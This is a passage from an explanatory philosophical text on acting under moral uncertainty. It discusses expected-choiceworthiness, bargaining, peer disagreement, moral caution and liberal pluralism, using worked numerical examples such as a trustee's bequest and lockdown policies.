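The factor of 100 is invented, but some real moral disagreements involve much larger factors. *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology* (Greaves and Ord, 2017) considers the Total View, which values a population by adding up the well-being of everyone who ever lives. A rival person-affecting view holds that only people who already exist matter. The two views agree about the value of helping an existing person, which gives them a common unit.

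Suppose the present generation could reduce the risk of imminent human extinction by one in 100,000 if everyone gave up 0.1 per cent of their lifetime well-being. Greaves and Ord assume that humanity would otherwise last another million years, with seven billion new people per century, or 70 trillion future lives in total. On the Total View, the reduction in risk is therefore worth 700 million lives. Seven billion people would each lose a thousandth of their well-being, which is equivalent to losing seven million lives. The net gain on the Total View is 693 million lives, 99 times the loss on the person-affecting view. Under MEC, people should make the sacrifice if their credence in the Total View is more than about 1 per cent of their credence in the person-affecting view.

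The credence in the Total View needed to favour settling other planets is lower still, at about one in 100 million. Greaves and Ord imagine that present people accept a 10 per cent lower quality of life for a century to start settlements that eventually reach 100,000 planets. Even if there were only ten settlements and they lasted a much shorter time, a modest credence in the Total View would still be enough to favour starting them.

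These results do not depend on anyone choosing a strange exchange rate. As the number of possible people grows, the stakes on the Total View grow without limit, while the stakes on the rival views that oppose it stay below some ceiling. With any credence above zero, the Total View therefore eventually decides the choice. On "critical level" views, however, an extra life makes the world better only if it is good enough. Someone with a credence of 0.4 in the Total View and 0.1 in a critical level view will choose as if they had a credence of 0.5 in a view with a critical level a fifth as high. If the extra lives would be mediocre and the original level was high, swamping could count against a larger population.

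MEC also implies a version of the conclusion that leads many people to reject the Total View. For any flourishing population, MEC ranks some vast population higher, even though its members' lives are barely above the averaged critical level. Greaves and Ord have some sympathy with readers who see this as a reason to reject MEC. They also point out that most rival views rank the flourishing population only modestly higher, whereas on the Total View the vast one is enormously better if it is big enough, so a person who takes stakes seriously has some reason to accept the result.

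### Ignoring small probabilities and limiting value

One remedy is to ignore any theory whose credence falls below some threshold. This does not help the trustee much, since 5 per cent is not a small probability, and few people would ignore a 5 per cent chance of killing someone. Like My Favourite Theory, a threshold also makes the result depend on how the trustee counts theories. With a threshold of 1 per cent, a trustee who divided the fidelity view into ten equally likely versions would ignore all of them, because each would have a credence of only 0.5 per cent.

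Small probabilities also add up. A person who ignores a separate one-in-a-thousand risk of disaster every day for ten years has about a 97 per cent chance of causing at least one.

Another remedy is to put an upper limit on how much value any outcome can have. A limit is natural for money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it seems reasonable to prefer a certain million dollars to a minuscule chance of any sum, however large. But saving a third person's life does not seem less important because one has already saved two others. And if the value of saving lives has a limit, then saving some number of lives has a value so close to it that a 50 per cent chance of saving that many is better than a 49.5 per cent chance of saving any larger number, even a trillion times as many.

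Low probabilities sometimes deserve great weight, too. Suppose a doctor can either help one of a million patients, chosen at random, or take a one-in-a-million chance of giving all of them slightly more help. Every patient has reason to prefer the second option, because it gives them the same chance of a larger benefit. Yet a doctor who chooses it will almost certainly help nobody. According to the encyclopedia, an agent who accepts such trades without limit must also rank some gambles above all of their possible outcomes, and may even pay to avoid learning the outcome.

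*Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) proves that no rule is more open to swamping than MEC, and proposes replacing the average with a median. In its example, a firefighting robot has time to enter only one of two rooms. The right room contains a collapsed person, and the left room has an even chance of containing four people. Utilitarianism, with a credence of 0.99, scores the left room −1 and the right room −2. A duty-based theory, with a credence of 0.01, scores them −10,000 and −1,000. Weighted by credence, the averages are about −101 and −12, so MEC sends the robot to the right. The median for each room is its utilitarian score, so the median rule would send the robot to the left.

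Using the median avoids swamping but has a serious drawback. When there are only two theories, the median always equals the score on the more probable one, so the rule selects the same option as My Favourite Theory and likewise takes no account of the stakes.

### Delegates and shares

Nick Bostrom and others suggested a different model, the moral parliament, in which delegates represent rival theories. *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2024) develops one version of it. If each theory had seats in proportion to the trustee's credence in it, and delegates could only vote, the welfare delegates would hold 95 of the 100 seats and win every vote. The other five can have influence only if delegates can also make deals.

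A simpler way to give each theory some influence is to divide the money. In Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, Jane is unsure whether to accept a theory that favours deworming pills for distant children or one that favours local soup kitchens. The paper defends the intuition that she should divide her fortune in proportion to her credences, and notes that large philanthropic funders already do something similar. MEC would rarely recommend this. If her credence in the first theory is 0.6, and on each theory a dollar does five times as much good when spent on the favoured cause as on the other, MEC implies that she should give everything to deworming.

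A proportional trustee would spend 95 per cent of the bequest on medicine and 5 per cent on the library even if the fidelity view had a million times as much at stake, so swamping is impossible. But 5 per cent of the bequest might not keep the library open for a month, and many choices, such as whether to push a man in front of a runaway trolley, cannot be divided at all.

Dividing resources can also produce a result that everyone agrees is bad. Kaczmarek and colleagues describe a donor who is equally torn between a theory on which creating happy people is good and a theory on which creating people is bad. If she divided her money in proportion to her confidence in each theory, she would give half to a fertility programme and half to contraception, and the two would cancel out. Buying malaria nets would be better on both theories. In another of their cases, which resembles Jill's choice of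 drugs, ten giraffes are trapped in one mineshaft and 20 canaries in another, and the agent is unsure how much canaries count. Dividing the available bricks between the shafts would kill all the animals, while leaving both shafts alone would save 60 per cent of each group.

Kaczmarek and colleagues therefore let the imaginary delegates make contracts. Each delegate starts with a share of the money proportional to the agent's credence in that delegate's theory, and gives up control of it only in return for something better. The two delegates in the donor's case would agree to buy nets. Where the agent cannot divide anything, each delegate instead holds a lottery ticket for the right to decide. An even lottery over the mineshafts averages 15 on the view that canaries count fully and 7.5 on the view that they count for less. Leaving both shafts alone scores 16 and 8, so both delegates would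 agree to that before the draw.

When no deal is possible, the choice is made by a lottery weighted by the agent's credences. Someone with a 10 per cent credence that they should push the man in front of the trolley would have a 10 per cent chance of pushing him. One of the three philosophers finds this plausible and another finds it wildly unattractive. They suggest that the agent could instead do whatever the lottery would most probably select. That spares the man, but when no deal is possible it amounts to My Favourite Option, and so it also takes no account of how serious a mistake would be.

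### A bargain over the bequest

Where several deals are possible, the delegates need a way to choose one. The usual solution comes from the mathematician John Nash. It looks at how much each party gains compared with the "disagreement point", which is what they would get if they failed to agree, and selects the deal with the highest product of gains. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in an earlier draft of their paper, adapt this to moral doubt by raising each theory's gain to the power of its credence. For the trustee, the product is

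N(X) = (welfare gain from X)^0.95 × (fidelity gain from X)^0.05

If the disagreement point is zero on both views, each gain equals the score in the original table. Option A has a welfare gain of 0 and option B has a fidelity gain of 0, so both products are 0. Option C's product is 60^0.95 × 60^0.05 = 60, so it wins.

If the trustee may also use lotteries, the result moves much closer to the view they think more likely. Suppose they choose C with probability *t* and B otherwise. The expected scores are 100 − 40*t* for welfare and 60*t* for fidelity, and the product is

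(100 − 40*t*)^0.95 × (60*t*)^0.05

The product is highest, at about 84, when *t* is 0.125. The trustee should then have an 87.5 per cent chance of buying medicine and a 12.5 per cent chance of splitting the money, for expected scores of 95 and 7.5. Splitting the money for certain gives a product of only 60. Drawing lots between the two extremes, with a 95 per cent chance of medicine and a 5 per cent chance of keeping the whole promise, would give scores of 95 and only 5. The bargain does better because splitting the money is an efficient way to satisfy the fidelity view.

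Multiplying every fidelity score by 100 multiplies every product by 100^0.05, or about 1.26, so the order of the products stays the same. Rescaling the welfare scores doesn't change the order either. The trustee therefore does not need to know how a point of fidelity compares with a point of welfare, and scaling up a theory's scores does not give it more influence.

Without lotteries, the trustee would have to split the money even if the credence in fidelity were one in a million, because any option with a gain of zero on either view has a product of zero. With lotteries, the chance of splitting is two and a half times the credence in fidelity, as long as that credence is below 0.4, so it approaches zero as the credence does.

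### What happens without a deal

Delegates exist only in the trustee's imagination, so there is no fact about what would happen if they failed to agree. Yet the choice of disagreement point can reverse the advice:

| If the delegates fail to agree | Welfare and fidelity scores | Recommended choice, with lotteries allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Each theory gets its worst score among the three options | 0 and 0 | B with 87.5 per cent probability, otherwise C |
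| The trustee draws lots, with a 95 per cent chance of B and 5 per cent of A | 95 and 5 | B with about 91.5 per cent probability, otherwise C |
| The library gets everything by default | 0 and 100 | A |
| The trustee buys a quack remedy that poisons many patients | −3,000 and 0 | A |

In the third row, the fidelity delegate already has the best possible result, so it has no reason to accept anything else. In the last row, failure to agree would be so terrible for the patients that the welfare delegate gains enormously from any deal, and keeps most of that gain even if it concedes the whole bequest. A theory with 5 per cent credence again determines the decision. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show that this can happen when the disagreement point is far worse on the probable theory but only slightly worse, or no worse, on the improbable one. Bargaining therefore resists swamping by theories that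 assign very large values, but an improbable theory can still dominate if the disagreement point is badly chosen.

Kaczmarek and colleagues have a principled reason for starting from proportional shares, since this gives each delegate a fair portion of the resources. But this reason may not persuade a trustee who finds it odd to think of moral theories as owning property.

### What bargaining gets wrong

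Ignoring the size of the stakes is sometimes a mistake. Suppose a diner has a credence of 0.6 that eating meat is fine and 0.4 that it is as bad as cannibalism, and only slightly prefers the taste. If there are just two dishes on the menu and each theory's worst result is the disagreement point, the Nash bargain gives the diner a 60 per cent chance of eating the meat. That chance would be the same if the possible wrong were no worse than queue-jumping. Maximising expected choiceworthiness (MEC) is sensitive to the stakes, which seems much more sensible here.

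The bargain also treats lotteries strangely. If benefits are strictly proportional to the money spent, it rates dividing a budget 60–40 between two causes no better than rolling a die to decide which one gets everything. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to divide their donations would be happy to roll the die instead. The trustee who follows the bargain faces the same problem, since there is a seven-in-eight chance that the library will get nothing.

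Harry Lloyd's report for the Happier Lives Institute adds that the bargain gives risk-averse theories a smaller share. Suppose a donor has a credence of 0.6 in a theory that favours global health and 0.4 in one that favours future generations, and the theories' delegates draw lots if they cannot agree. If both theories are risk-neutral, global health gets 60 per cent of the money. If the first theory is risk-averse in a particular way, its delegate will accept less to avoid the draw, and global health gets only about half. It is hard to see why a theory's attitude to risk should reduce its share. The rule also cannot include theories whose treatment of risk does not fit standard expected utility, such as some versions of deontology.

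The most serious difficulty may be deciding how many choices to put into one bargain. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine Jenny, who can kill one person or let two die, and can also give a million dollars either to homeless people or to preventing human extinction. She finds utilitarianism and common-sense morality equally plausible. Utilitarianism slightly favours killing the one person and strongly favours preventing extinction, while common-sense morality strongly opposes the killing and slightly favours giving to the homeless.

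If Jenny treats the two choices as a single decision, she should let the two people die and fund extinction prevention, which scores 9 under both theories on scales from −10 to 10. This follows each theory on the issue where its stakes are highest. If she treats them as separate decisions, she should toss a coin for each. She then has a one-in-four chance of both killing someone and funding the homeless, which scores −9 under both theories.

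Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that an agent should bargain over the plans she is able to decide on now. This works well for Jenny, who can easily consider all four combinations, but nobody can plan every choice for the rest of a lifetime. People also differ in how much they can plan at once, and it would be surprising if a better memory changed what someone ought to do about a promise. In their 2019 draft, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively judged bargaining inferior to at least one version of MEC, but by 2024, according to Kaczmarek and colleagues, they thought it neither obviously superior nor clearly inferior.

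### Asking what one would want

*Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty* (Makins, 2025) keeps MEC's averaging but changes the numbers being averaged. A person asks how much they would desire an option if a theory were true, rather than how much value the theory assigns to it. The answer can reflect their other concerns as well as morality. This method also lets them include theories that assign no numbers, such as the Ten Commandments, because people can usually tell how strongly they would want to avoid lying if lying were forbidden.

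The trustee might imagine that only fidelity counts and find that they would then care about the promise 10 times, rather than 100 times, as much as they would care about the medicine if only welfare counted. The averages for A, B and C would then be 50, 95 and 87, and the trustee should buy the medicine. If they would care 20 times as much, the averages would be 100, 95 and 117, and they should split the money. The stakes still affect the decision, but their size under each theory depends on how much the trustee would care if that theory were true.

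Makins considers an objection from philosophers who think that anyone who judges an act right must be motivated to do it. If this means only that moral judgement provides some motivation, the proposal still works, because the motivation need not match the stakes. If it means that moral judgement always overrides other motives, swamping occurs again, and a high-stakes theory controls the agent's choices. Makins replies that people who hold this stronger view should not be surprised by that result.

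Makins intends the proposal only as an account of how to pursue the aims one has, and it works as that. It is less helpful to a trustee who wants to know how much they *ought* to care. Someone who wouldn't care about an act even supposing it was gravely wrong avoids swamping through indifference. A perfectly conscientious trustee, whose desires would match whatever the true theory said, would again have a fidelity score of 10,000.

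### Whether pluralists are less exposed

A pluralist who is sure of the weights has no low-credence theory to worry about. Pluralists who are unsure of the weights still treat each value as one consideration among several, but whether this makes them safer than unsure monists again depends on what they hold constant across the possible weights.

Suppose a trustee is certain that fidelity and welfare both matter, but is 95 per cent sure that a point of fidelity is worth half a point of welfare and 5 per cent sure that it is worth 100 points. If a point of welfare always has the same value, a point of fidelity is worth 5.475 points of welfare on average. A then scores 547.5, B 100 and C 388.5, so the trustee should choose A and give everything to the library. But if the two weights must always add up to 1, fidelity's weight is either one-third or about 0.99, and averages about 0.37. A then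 scores about 37, B 63 and C 60, so the trustee should choose B and buy the medicine.

Making the weights add up to 1 protects the pluralist because no value can have a weight greater than 1. But it also implies that medicine would matter less if promises mattered more, which someone who has seen what the illness does to patients might reasonably deny.

A better defence is to have firm views about the weights. Ross was sure that helping the victims of an accident outweighs keeping a trivial promise. A trustee who shares that confidence can rule out an exchange rate of 100 to one for most promises, though perhaps not for every duty. A pluralist who agrees with Berlin that there should be absolute barriers against torture may accept enormous stakes for torture but not for other acts.

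Even a pluralist who gives each value a firm weight can be led to extreme choices by large quantities. If future lives are one basic value among several, and each life adds the same amount, then enough possible lives will outweigh every promise, friendship and work of art. The resulting choices are as extreme as those caused by swamping, but this is a different problem because the pluralist may be certain of the theory. A pluralist could avoid it by holding that each extra life adds less value than the one before, but that faces the same objection as limiting the value of saving lives. Most pluralists also have some credence in theories such as the Total View, and under MEC even a little credence may determine how they should act towards the future.

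## Whether disagreement calls for less confidence and a safer course

Firm views about how much promises and welfare count can protect a trustee from swamping, but they are harder to hold when someone equally thoughtful disagrees. Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian utilitarian, argued in *The Methods of Ethics* that if two people's judgements directly conflict, at least one of them is wrong. He thought that a person with no more reason to suspect the other of error than themselves should then become neutral, at least for a time.

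Sidgwick's claim is about belief. A neutral trustee still has to do something with the bequest, and it takes a further argument to show that they should do whatever is safest.

### Splitting the difference

Matheson (2016), in *Moral Caution and the Epistemology of Disagreement*, adapts an example from the philosopher David Christensen. Eleven colleagues agree to add a 20 per cent tip to a restaurant bill and divide it evenly. Each works out the share alone, and all are about equally good at such sums. Five get $33, four get $27 and two get $31. Matheson thinks all eleven, including those who got it right, should suspend judgement until they check.

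The colleagues are epistemic peers, with equally good evidence and equal skill at assessing it. On conciliatory views, people who find that a peer disagrees should move towards the peer's opinion, and the simplest version gives both opinions equal weight. On steadfast views, it can be rational for them to keep their original opinion.

Moving toward a peer's view does not always change what a person should do. Suppose the trustee has a credence of 0.8 that only welfare counts and 0.2 that only fidelity does, while a co-trustee, whom the trustee regards as a peer, has the reverse. If equal weight means averaging, both should move to 0.5 in each view. Under MEC, if points are worth the same in both columns of the table, the trustee should then split the money instead of buying medicine. But if the co-trustee's credence in the welfare view were 0.5, the average would be 0.65, and the trustee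 should still buy medicine.

Defenders of steadfast views, such as Thomas Kelly, can reply that a person who has followed a sound argument still has that argument after meeting someone who rejects it. But a fallacious argument can seem just as sound to the person who accepts it. Christensen therefore proposes that people should judge a critic's reliability without relying on the reasoning in dispute. This seems right in the restaurant case, where someone who got $33 should not conclude that the others are bad at arithmetic just because they got a different answer.

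Matheson adds that even if one person may keep their view when one peer disagrees, doing so is harder to justify when many do. If nine people do a calculation and get $37 while a tenth gets $39, the tenth has probably made a mistake. This assumes that the nine worked separately. Agreement among nine philosophers who all learned their ethics from the same teacher is weaker evidence than agreement among nine who reached the same view independently.

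### Who counts as a moral peer

The colleagues know one another's track record in arithmetic and can settle their disagreement with a calculator. Matheson concedes that ethics has no comparable way to check answers, which makes it hard to tell who is usually right.

Adam Elga, who defends giving a peer's opinion the same weight as one's own, argued in 2007 that his view affects moral disputes less than people fear. Two people who disagree about abortion usually disagree about many related questions, such as whether a fetus has a right to life. Each thinks the other is wrong about most of these questions, so neither has reason to regard the other as equally likely to be right about abortion.

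Discounting critics because they seem wrong about many other moral questions makes it too easy to dismiss them. John Newton, who wrote "Amazing Grace", captained a slave ship before he became an abolitionist. Moller (2011) points out in *Abortion and Moral Risk* that Newton learned no new facts about the trade before he changed his mind, and was already religious while he took part in it. As a captain, he could have reasoned that abolitionists were wrong about so many moral questions that their opinion of slavery did not matter.

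People can partly avoid this problem by looking for signs of reliability that do not depend on the moral question, such as whether someone knows the facts, reasons consistently and has anything to gain. Newton later wrote that "custom, example, and interest" had blinded him, and anyone could have seen that a slave trader had an interest in thinking slavery acceptable. But a consistent fanatic with nothing to gain would pass all these tests. To rule him out, people need some moral views of their own, though they can use ones that are not in dispute. If the two trustees agree about cruelty, slavery and most promises, they have good reason to take each other seriously about this one.

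Matheson thinks doubts about expertise give anyone with firm opinions a further reason to question them. If even the people best placed to answer moral questions are often wrong, everyone else should be less confident too.

Critics object that conciliatory views undermine themselves, because philosophers disagree about them too. Matheson replies that this would make the views unjustified but not false, and that their rivals would be in the same position. He also argues that a person who should suspend judgement about how to treat disagreement should suspend judgement about the disputed question. That seems too strong. Suppose the trustee thinks it equally likely that they should keep their confidence at 0.8 or lower it to 0.5. A natural compromise is 0.65, which is lower than before but not neutral, and still high enough to favour the medicine.

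### Disagreement about weights

Sidgwick assumed that when two judgements conflict, at least one contains an error. But if there are several basic values and more than one permissible way to weigh them, two people can choose differently without either making a mistake.

Suppose both trustees are pluralists. One gives welfare a weight of 0.7 and wants to buy medicine, and the other gives it 0.3 and wants to keep the promise. If any weight from 0.3 to 0.8 is acceptable, both choices are permissible, and learning of the other's choice gives neither trustee a reason to change. This kind of disagreement should make people less sure that their choice is required, without making them doubt that it is permissible.

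If only one weight is correct, Sidgwick's argument applies again. At least one trustee is mistaken, and if they are peers, each should move towards 0.5 and split the money.

The trustees may not know whether several weightings are permissible or only one is correct, and they cannot find out from the disagreement itself. We would expect careful people who know the same facts to keep disagreeing if several weightings were permissible, or if only one were correct but very hard to find. A trustee who does not know which is true has some reason to split the money, because a weight of 0.5 is in the permissible range if there is one, and is a sensible compromise if there is not.

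Pluralism can also make disagreement harder to dismiss. A monist who cares only about welfare may think that a defender of promises is confused about ethics in general. A pluralist sees the same person as responding to a real value, though perhaps overrating it. The pluralist and the defender of promises will agree about many related questions, so Elga's reason for discounting opponents is weaker. Pluralists may therefore have more moral peers than monists do, and more reason to worry when those peers disagree with them, unless they have grounds for thinking that neither side is mistaken.

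### Doubtful consciences

Someone who has become less confident might still see no reason to act differently. The political philosopher Simon May, whom Moller quotes, calls the bare possibility of being wrong "normatively inert". He thinks it gives a politician no reason to change a policy unless independent reasons show that the policy is mistaken.

Moller replies with the case of Frank, the dean of a medical school, who can carry out some research under plan A or plan B. Plan A involves slightly less paperwork. All ten members of his ethics committee are sure that plan B is permissible, but four think plan A would be a moral catastrophe. Frank cannot look into the question himself, and he trusts the committee. If he chooses plan A to save some paperwork, he seems to care very little about doing wrong, even though most of his advisers think plan A is fine.

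Catholic theologians argued about such cases at length in the seventeenth century. Suppose a merchant wants to sign a contract that some authorities consider usury and others consider an honest sale. The theologians had several rules for him:

- On the rigorist view, also called tutiorism, he must take the safer side and refuse to sign.
- On probabiliorism, he must follow whichever opinion has the better support.
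- On probabilism, he may sign if a "probable" opinion permits it, even if the opposite opinion is more probable.

A probable opinion was one with respectable support, for example from a recognised Doctor of the Church. It did not have to be more likely true than false. The Spanish theologian Bartolomé de Medina advanced probabilism in the sixteenth century, and many Jesuits defended it. They could appeal to the maxim that a doubtful law does not bind, so people remain free to act until someone makes a clear enough case against it.

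The most permissive writers allowed an act if even one opinion supported it, however many opposed it. With enough authorities to choose from, a merchant could nearly always find one who approved of his contract. By the middle of the seventeenth century this had become a scandal, and Blaise Pascal attacked the Jesuits over it in his *Provincial Letters*.

Rigorism has the opposite fault. Moller points out that a rule against ever taking moral risks would require people to ruin their lives to avoid a minuscule chance of a trivial wrong. It would also forbid every option when each one might be wrong. In 1690 Pope Alexander VIII condemned the strictest version of rigorism, which forbade people to follow even the most probable of the permissive opinions.

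Rigorism suits the merchant's case because nobody thinks he has a duty to sign, so he can safely refuse. The trustee has no safe option, but a rigorist could still tell them to do whatever is *least likely* to be wrong, which is how Matheson describes the rigorist's rule. That rule is much the same as My Favourite Option, and it also ignores how serious a wrong might be.

### Three principles of caution

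Modern defenders of caution try to avoid the rigorists' mistakes. They make different claims:

- Moller holds that a risk of doing wrong gives a person a moral reason not to act. The reason can be weak or strong, and other considerations can outweigh it.
- Guerrero (2007), in *Don't Know, Don't Kill*, holds that if someone knows that she does not know whether a living organism has significant moral status, she is to blame for killing it or having it killed, unless she believes that something of substantial moral significance compels her to.
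- Matheson's principle applies to someone who has considered whether an act is wrong. If she ought to believe that it is a serious moral wrong, or ought to suspend judgement about this, and she knows that not doing it is not wrong, then she morally should not do it.

Guerrero's principle is about blame. In his example, Douglas thinks hard about whether pigs have the kind of moral status that would make it wrong to kill them for food, but cannot decide. He could eat other meals that he would enjoy and knows to be permissible, but he kills and eats a pig because he likes the taste. Guerrero thinks Douglas is to blame for killing the pig, though not for his ignorance, and would be to blame even if pigs turned out to have no such status.

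Matheson's principle is about what a person should do, and it is the one that relies directly on disagreement. Informed and open-minded philosophers are divided over whether eating animals is seriously wrong, so he thinks everyone should suspend judgement. Almost none of them think it is wrong not to eat animals, so everyone can know that not eating them is permissible. He concludes that people should not eat animals unless they need to for survival. He reaches no verdict about cancer research on animals, because many experts think failing to do it would be seriously wrong.

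Moller thinks people should admit that they may be wrong because complex moral reasoning is difficult and they have often changed their minds, rather than because of disagreement as such. He offers the analogy of a husband who stakes the family farm on a company's shares after some intricate calculations. The husband may be right to believe his analysis, but he would be foolish to ignore how easily such analyses go wrong.

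Matheson argues that ignorance can limit what people may do. Matheson's example is a group of friends who are throwing things on a bonfire when a crate arrives marked "living organisms". It could contain cacti, rabbits or a child, so they must not burn it until they have looked inside. The example is convincing, but the friends are unsure about a fact. Harman and Weatherson would agree about the crate but deny that anything follows for someone who knows exactly what is inside and is unsure only whether burning it is wrong.

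A more troubling case for Matheson is a society whose moral experts are evenly divided about interracial marriage. His principle would seem to forbid such marriages there. He replies that someone who reasonably believes that moral progress depends on her defying convention may not know that holding back is permissible, in which case the principle does not apply. But most couples marry for love and have no such belief. For them, Matheson accepts that other people's confusion can reduce the morally permissible options, and says that thinking may have to improve before behaviour can. It is hard to accept that such a couple would be doing wrong by marrying. Under probabilism, the same division among the experts would leave them free to marry.

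### Risks on both sides of the menu

Defenders of caution favour the example of diet because one option looks completely safe. *Uncertainty and Utilitarianism* describes a diner who takes only two views seriously. One view permits both meat and vegetables, and the other permits only vegetables. The diner therefore cannot do wrong by ordering vegetables. Moller likewise thinks that no moral view forbids avoiding meat.

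In *Practical Ethics Given Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill (2019) thinks such arguments are too simple. In a case like Alice's restaurant meal, if eating meat is not wrong, the diner's enjoyment makes it the better choice all things considered. Vegetables are then worse on one of the two views, so the diner has to weigh the views against each other.

In this case, weighing the stakes may still favour vegetables. Suppose ordering meat is 1 point better than ordering vegetables if eating meat is permissible, and 100 points worse if it is wrong. Under maximising expected choiceworthiness (MEC), the diner should order vegetables if the chance that eating meat is wrong is above about 1 per cent.

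The risks are more evenly balanced if the diner might also have a duty to give money to the poor. If a strict vegetarian diet cost an extra $1.53 a week, the extra spending over 40 years would equal the amount that MacAskill estimates could save a life. MacAskill accepts that vegetarians may typically spend less than others, but points out that someone willing to eat whatever is cheapest cannot save money by ruling out some foods.

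Suppose, with invented numbers, that a diner has a credence of 0.8 that they ought to give away whatever they can save on food, and a credence of 0.1 that 40 years of eating meat is as bad as letting *n* people die. If the savings from eating meat would save one life, choosing the more expensive vegetarian diet is as bad, in expectation, as letting 0.8 people die, and eating meat is as bad as letting 0.1*n* people die. The diner should give up meat if *n* is above 8, but should eat the cheaper diet and donate the savings if *n* is below 8. This case for eating meat applies only to someone who would really donate the money rather than spend it on themselves.

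MacAskill also argues that doubts about different moral issues interact. For example, a diner with some credence in the Total View has to consider whether farm animals have lives worth living. If beef cattle do, buying beef may help bring good lives into existence, which counts in favour of eating it. If caged hens have miserable lives, the same view counts against buying their eggs. The result also depends on how the diner compares the stakes across different moral views.

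These points are a smaller problem for Moller than for Matheson, because Moller already tells people to consider the *net* risk, the risk of acting minus the risk of not acting. Matheson can say that a near-consensus among experts is enough for the diner to know that avoiding meat is permissible, despite small doubts. But his principle then forbids acts because of one moral doubt while ignoring less likely wrongs on the other side, however grave, and a cautious person would want to consider both.

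Matheson's principle also ignores how much a person must give up to be cautious. Giving up bacon is a minor sacrifice, but an unwanted pregnancy can change the course of a woman's life. Experts disagree about whether abortion is seriously wrong, and few think that continuing a pregnancy usually is, so the principle would seem to forbid most abortions, whatever the reasons for them. Pope John Paul II drew a similar conclusion, arguing that the mere probability that an embryo is a person would justify an absolute ban on killing it.

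Moller's conclusion is weaker. He thinks the risk that abortion is wrong gives most women a moral reason to avoid it, probably not a weak one, but that other considerations can override it. He considers how likely abortion is to be wrong, how serious the wrong would be, how great a burden it would be for the woman not to have one, and how far she is responsible for facing the choice. He also denies that the argument obviously supports making abortion a crime. Moller noticed that audiences were much more receptive when he used vegetarianism as his main example than when he used abortion. Some of them may have been judging the argument by whether they liked its conclusion, but avoiding abortion is a greater burden than avoiding meat, which is a good reason to treat the two cases differently.

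### Which course is the safe one?

Governments often have to take moral risks on behalf of people who disagree, and van de Poel (2025), in *Acceptable risk under moral uncertainty*, illustrates the difficulty with lockdowns during the COVID-19 pandemic. An imaginary official knows what each policy would bring about but is unsure which of three moral theories is right. The official's credences are in brackets:

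| Policy | Utilitarian (0.3) | Social justice (0.5) | Libertarian (0.2) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No lockdown | 30 | 10 | 60 | 26 |
| Partial lockdown | 50 | 20 | 5 | 26 |
| Full lockdown | 20 | 50 | 0 | 31 |

A full lockdown ranks first under both MEC and My Favourite Theory. A partial lockdown ranks first under the Borda method. It also ranks first when the policies are compared in pairs, because it beats no lockdown and ties with a full one. If the official chooses the policy most likely to be permissible, no lockdown ties with a full one. No lockdown ranks first under the worst-case rule, because its lowest score is 10, compared with 5 and 0 for the others.

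The most cautious of these rules therefore leads to the policy that many people would consider reckless, and it does so because of the libertarian theory, in which the official has the least confidence. The result also depends on how the official compares the theories. If all the libertarian scores were three times as large, a partial lockdown would have the best worst-case score, 15. An official cannot choose the safer policy without first deciding whether deaths or lost freedoms are the greater danger.

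Van de Poel rejects MEC partly because a government must give citizens moral reasons for the risks it imposes on them, and it would sound technocratic to say that a policy had the highest average. This objection seems overstated, since an official could explain that protecting vulnerable people seemed more likely to matter most, and that those people had much at stake. But the official would find it harder to explain a choice that had depended on a theory they thought improbable.

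Van de Poel also questions whether only one of the theories can be right. Each may identify a genuine reason, in which case the official should care about overall benefit, the vulnerable *and* liberty. The official would then be a kind of pluralist, and the numbers in brackets would describe the problem poorly. Van de Poel recommends deliberating about all these reasons together. He does not offer a complete method for this, and accepts that calculation may still help if no option is acceptable on every credible view.

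On his account, doubt is one of the things to deliberate about, because it can create new reasons. An official who is in doubt may have reason to take extra precautions, choose a policy that can change as people learn more, or look for options nobody has considered. The trustee could do the last of these by asking the villagers to waive the promise. If they agreed, buying the medicine would break faith with no one, so the trustee could do it whichever view was true. If they refused, the trustee would still have to decide whether the promise or the medicine mattered more.

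## Acting towards people who hold other values

A trustee who is certain that the medicine matters more than the promise has no moral doubt to hedge against, but if the villagers refuse to waive the promise, their objection might still give the trustee a reason to hold back. Many pluralists believe that people should tolerate those who hold other values, however confident they are of their own. Their main argument concerns governments, which can force people to live by values they reject.

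### From many values to toleration

Berlin saw a natural affinity between pluralism and liberalism, but usually stopped short of claiming that one follows logically from the other. William Galston, a political theorist who advised President Clinton, and George Crowder, another political theorist, have developed fuller arguments. The core of the case is:

1. There are several basic values, and no general ranking of them is correct for everyone.
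2. Each way of life, such as a monk's or an entrepreneur's, gives some of these values priority over others.
3. So, among the ways of life that meet a minimum standard of decency, none is best for everyone.
4. A government therefore cannot justify forcing people into one of them by claiming that it is the best.
5. A government should not force people to live in a particular way without a good justification.
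6. So it should let people choose among the decent ways of life.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Berlin thought that choosing between conflicting values is central to being a moral agent. This gives another reason to care about the choice, though the encyclopedia points out that Berlin's assumption does not follow from pluralism.

In *The Practice of Liberal Pluralism*, Galston defends "expressive liberty", which extends the free exercise of religion to every comprehensive view of how to live, religious or not. On his view, a government should generally not interfere with a strict religious community, even if its members give little weight to personal freedom, as long as they can leave.

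Crowder argued in 2002 that anyone who accepts that many values contribute to human flourishing should promote as many of them as possible, and that this requires a diverse society. But diversity does not guarantee liberty, because a ruler could preserve many ways of life by assigning each family to one and forbidding anyone to switch.

The six steps work best against a government that restricts a choice because it thinks the choice is a mistake. If a council closes a monastery because it considers contemplation a waste of a life, and contemplation is a real good, the council has no good reason to close it. Other governments may have better reasons for restricting people's choices.

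### Liberty as one value among many

The philosopher John Gray accepts pluralism but thinks it undermines liberalism's claim to be right for every society. As Sandel's question to Berlin implied, liberty is only one value among many, so nothing guarantees that it comes before order, equality or tradition.

Suppose a small country requires all its schools to teach in a threatened local language. Its government admits that parents' freedom to choose a school is valuable, and that other countries may reasonably give that freedom more weight, but it cares more about keeping the language alive. Step 4 does not apply, because the government never claims that its way of life is best for everyone. The government also has the kind of justification that step 5 requires. A liberal may think the justification is too weak, but needs an argument besides pluralism to show that it is.

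Richard Arneson argues, in a related objection to Galston in *Value Pluralism Does Not Support Liberalism*, that pluralism creates no presumption in favour of liberty. Step 5 assumes that it does. Galston, quoted in The American Prospect's *Liberal Pluralism*, also calls for public institutions that give "maximum feasible space" to people's differences. Someone who thinks that no value has general priority needs a special reason to maximise the space for any one value.

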